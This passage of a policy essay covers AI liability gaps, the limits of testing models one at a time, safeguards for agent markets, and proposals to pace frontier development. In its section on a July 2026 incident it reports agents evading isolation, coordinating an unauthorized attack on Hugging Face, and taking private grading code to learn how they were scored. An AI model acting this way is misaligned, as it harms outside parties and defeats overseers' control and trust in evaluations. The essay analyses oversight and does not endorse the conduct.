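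The directive also excludes much of the harm a dangerous capability could do. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries to people, but not for money the agent loses. Its example is JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses its agent causes. If criminals use small models to shut down a hospital, the hospital can't claim under the directive for its equipment or its professional data. An injured patient could claim against the maker of the hospital's defective software, and the criminals' part in the attack would not reduce the maker's liability.

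She would have much more trouble suing the developers of the models the criminals used. She would first have to identify the models and then show that they were defective, when they may have worked as intended. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. A company that releases a free model as part of its business could still be covered, but a hobbyist who shares an adapter probably would not be. Pesce writes of free model weights in *A Crowded Frontier* that "nobody stands behind them, nobody carries liability for them".

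European politicians disagree about whether to fill these gaps. The Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want a new law, while center-right members think the AI Act is enough. OpenAI's Sam Altman has suggested liability rules for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Such a rule would suit a frontier laboratory's model, but it would not cover a system of several models if none of them could carry out the attack alone.

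### Why testing models one at a time is not enough

In the invented case, the medicines specialist, the diet specialist and the judge could each have passed testing. Engineers have long tested cars, aircraft and medical devices under the conditions where people will use them. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this "downstream" safety and contrasts it with the "upstream" work common in frontier AI, which examines a model apart from any particular use.

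The same problem arises with deliberate misuse. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2025) finds that testing models individually is inadequate, because people can misuse a combination of models even when each is safe alone.

Testing every combination isn't practical, because a market with 1,000 specialists has 499,500 possible pairs and about 166 million possible groups of three, and each model update creates new combinations to test. Testing the system a company plans to sell is more realistic, but random tests can miss rare combinations of facts. If one question in 1,000 contains two facts that the router must keep together, a test of 500 random questions has only a 39% chance of including at least one such question. An app that answers 100,000 questions a month would receive about 100 of them. Testers therefore need to search deliberately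 for questions that are dangerous to split.

*RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) proposes judging the whole set of rules by which a system chooses models, checks answers and calls in people. It calls a router "also a safety policy" because the router determines how much competence and oversight each request gets. Under this framework, a company can weigh the cost of ordinary mistakes against the cost of preventing them, but severe harms have a fixed limit that no saving can justify exceeding. If the limit is one severe error in 100,000 answers, a system that makes one in 10,000 is unacceptable even at a fifth of the price of a safer one. The paper also warns that a system close to its computing limit may switch off a checking step when busy, so a test on a quiet day can give too good a result.

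Tests of single models can still be useful. The Berkman Klein Center's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) summarizes an essay in which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared making a model that nobody can misuse to making a computer that nobody can use for bad things. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it. This seems right, especially for open-weight models, because a developer can't control what people will build around such a model and so has to make it safer before release. In the invented case, no test of the base model would have prevented the injury, but a test could show that a base model contains too much information about making biological weapons to release.

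### The July 2026 incident

During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, many OpenAI agents worked together to break into Hugging Face, which OpenAI had not intended. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the evaluation scored them.

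In a separate episode on July 19, five agents used other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's research computers and retrieve private grading code, according to an OpenAI account that Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (November 2026). Testing one agent alone could not have shown how hundreds would behave once they could communicate.

But it was clear whom to ask about it, because one company had built the agents, started the evaluation and kept the records. METR could investigate there. On November 16, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). The European Commission could also demand information. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said that the Commission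 began asking developers about their safety practices about three weeks after its enforcement powers started in August. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were reportedly among them.

If the 700 agents had belonged to 300 companies, investigators would have had to find the companies before collecting the records. Each company might have had messages from only two or three agents, which could have looked harmless on their own. California would have had to show what each company contributed and what it should have foreseen.

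Having one responsible company made the incident easier to investigate but didn't prevent it. It also doesn't settle every legal question, since some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). Agents from one laboratory may be more likely to go wrong together because they share a model. A group of agents from different developers might have included some that refused to join or that reported the others, though nobody has tested this at a similar scale.

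### Do more companies mean more checks?

Supporters of a small-model market can reply that the extra companies make harm less likely. In the invented case, four companies besides the base-model developer had a chance to catch the mistake, while a laboratory selling the same app might have had only its own safety team. Independent companies also have less reason to hide one another's faults.

How much it helps to have several companies check a system depends on how carefully and independently each one checks. If five companies each catch 80% of serious faults independently, about one fault in 3,000 gets past them all. But each may check less carefully because it expects the others to catch any problem. If each catches only 25%, then 24% of faults get through, compared with 20% for a single company that catches 80% and knows it is responsible. The five checks would also be less independent,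 and so catch fewer faults, if the models shared a base or the judges shared blind spots.

The checks also have to cover the whole exchange. Ten more judges given only half of the woman's question would have made the same mistake. A pharmacist who read all of it could have caught the mistake and, if she had the authority, stopped the reply. A market of many models can therefore add useful checks, but someone has to see the whole system and be able to stop it. Product liability gives the deployer a reason to take on that job, but nobody has a similar reason when the person assembling the system wants it to do harm.

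### Safeguards for a market of agents

Tomašev and colleagues, who warn that general ability might emerge from many agents together, propose building the missing oversight into the market. Each agent, including any created by other agents, would have a permanent digital identity tied to a verified legal owner. The market would record agents' actions and decisions in a log that nobody could secretly change. In the invented case, anyone reading that log could see within minutes that the router had separated the drug from the illness. A court could also use the log to help divide the cost among the companies.

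Agents would earn reputations, and those that broke the rules would lose access. Before taking a high-risk job, an agent would deposit money, which it would lose if an independent AI judge found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. The deposit needed depends on how often the market catches bad behavior. If a harmful job pays $10,000 and the market catches one in five such jobs, the deposit must be more than $50,000 to make the job unprofitable on average. If the market catches only one in a hundred, the deposit must be more than $1 million. A large company could afford that more easily than a small one, so strict deposits might push out the small developers that the market is supposed to help.

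The agents would work inside a controlled environment, with limited, monitored connections to the internet, banks and other outside systems. Automatic limits would slow or stop trading if activity suddenly increased. Human reviewers would approve important actions, though Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a capable system could overwhelm or manipulate the reviewers. They also propose watching for groups of agents that begin to solve problems none of them could solve alone, which would partly make up for the limits of testing models one at a time. This monitoring could have been useful in July, when the warning sign was communication among agents supposed to be isolated.

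With these safeguards, Tomašev and colleagues think a group of agents might be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers can watch messages between agents more easily than they can interpret one model's internal workings. That is plausible if the agents have to use the monitored channels. But the same openness would limit what the market could do, since every connection that makes an agent useful to a customer also gives it a way to cause harm outside the market.

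Several groups could enforce the rules. The market's operator could exclude an agent immediately. Licensed private auditors could certify agents, and insurers could charge more for risky ones or refuse to cover them. Governments would license the auditors and decide who is liable when a group of agents causes harm. Tomašev and colleagues compare this kind of liability to company law, which treats a firm as a single legal entity responsible for what its employees do together. Under a similar rule, whoever registers a group of agents would be responsible for what the group does.

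Insurers seem the most promising choice for vetting systems to prevent accidents, because they would lose money if they approved bad systems, and a hospital could refuse to buy an uninsured one. They would be less useful for catastrophes, because there is little past data for setting premiums and the damage could exceed what an insurer could pay. Auditors have a weaker incentive to reject bad systems, because the companies they certify may also be their customers.

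The main weakness of the market's safeguards is that criminals can avoid them by not joining the market. Someone who downloads open-weight models can assemble them at home without identifying themselves, paying a deposit or keeping a log. The market's rules would still keep that person from using some helpful services, such as hosted specialists and expert judges, but wouldn't affect models already on their computer. The safeguards are therefore better suited to honest companies' mistakes than to deliberate attacks.

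These measures would also give a lot of power to whoever runs the registry, the log and the judges. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the agents themselves, might take control of this central infrastructure. A market meant to disperse power would then depend on one organization that could shut anyone out. Separate registries with shared standards would reduce this danger, but an agent banned from one might move to another. Tomašev and colleagues also say many of their measures are not yet fully developed.

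### Pacing a few laboratories or thousands of developers

Several proposals in 2026 would slow frontier AI development. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made more detailed proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), including evaluators inside laboratories, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, November 2026). A laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

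All of these measures are much easier to apply to a few laboratories. A government can place evaluators in five companies and get to know their largest data centers, but it can't do this with 5,000 companies, many of which adapt models on rented or ordinary hardware. An agreement among many competitors is also fragile, because if one company breaks it, the others may feel they must do the same.

A pacing agreement would need to cover only the developers close enough to the frontier to overtake its members, so thousands of small developers wouldn't necessarily have to sign. The agreement is mainly meant to delay the first arrival of new capabilities, and a company that can't afford frontier training is unlikely to reach most of them first. A market of small models makes covering the necessary developers harder if it helps more companies get close to the frontier, but it makes little difference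 if the specialized models stay well behind.

Slowing only the leaders could use up the time that defenders need. If the leaders paused for 90 days while everyone else kept their pace, they would lose almost all of the 93-day lead that Raschka measured. The loss would probably be smaller, because followers learn from the leaders' methods and outputs and might slow down too. Also, Amodei's proposed wait would apply only to using a model to build its successor, so defenders could use the new model during the wait.

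Composed systems also make limits on individual models less reliable. OpenAI suggested measuring models by their loss, a measure Kaplan has already criticized as incomplete. Loss also wouldn't reflect improvements in how models are organized, which let copies of one model solve many more mathematics problems in the experiment by Lattimer and colleagues. A laboratory could keep each model below the limit and still build a much more capable system. A better limit would apply to the strongest system a laboratory can assemble. Testing for this is possible inside a few laboratories, but not across a market where anyone can try a new combination.

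Rules for frontier models could also protect the companies they restrict. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Pesce similarly argues that licensing the most capable models may be the laboratories' last durable advantage over free ones. Exempting small developers would reduce this problem with little loss of safety, as long as their models and the systems built from them stay well behind the frontier. To know whether they do, governments would have to regularly test systems composed of small models. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's model rules do not require such tests for models below their thresholds.
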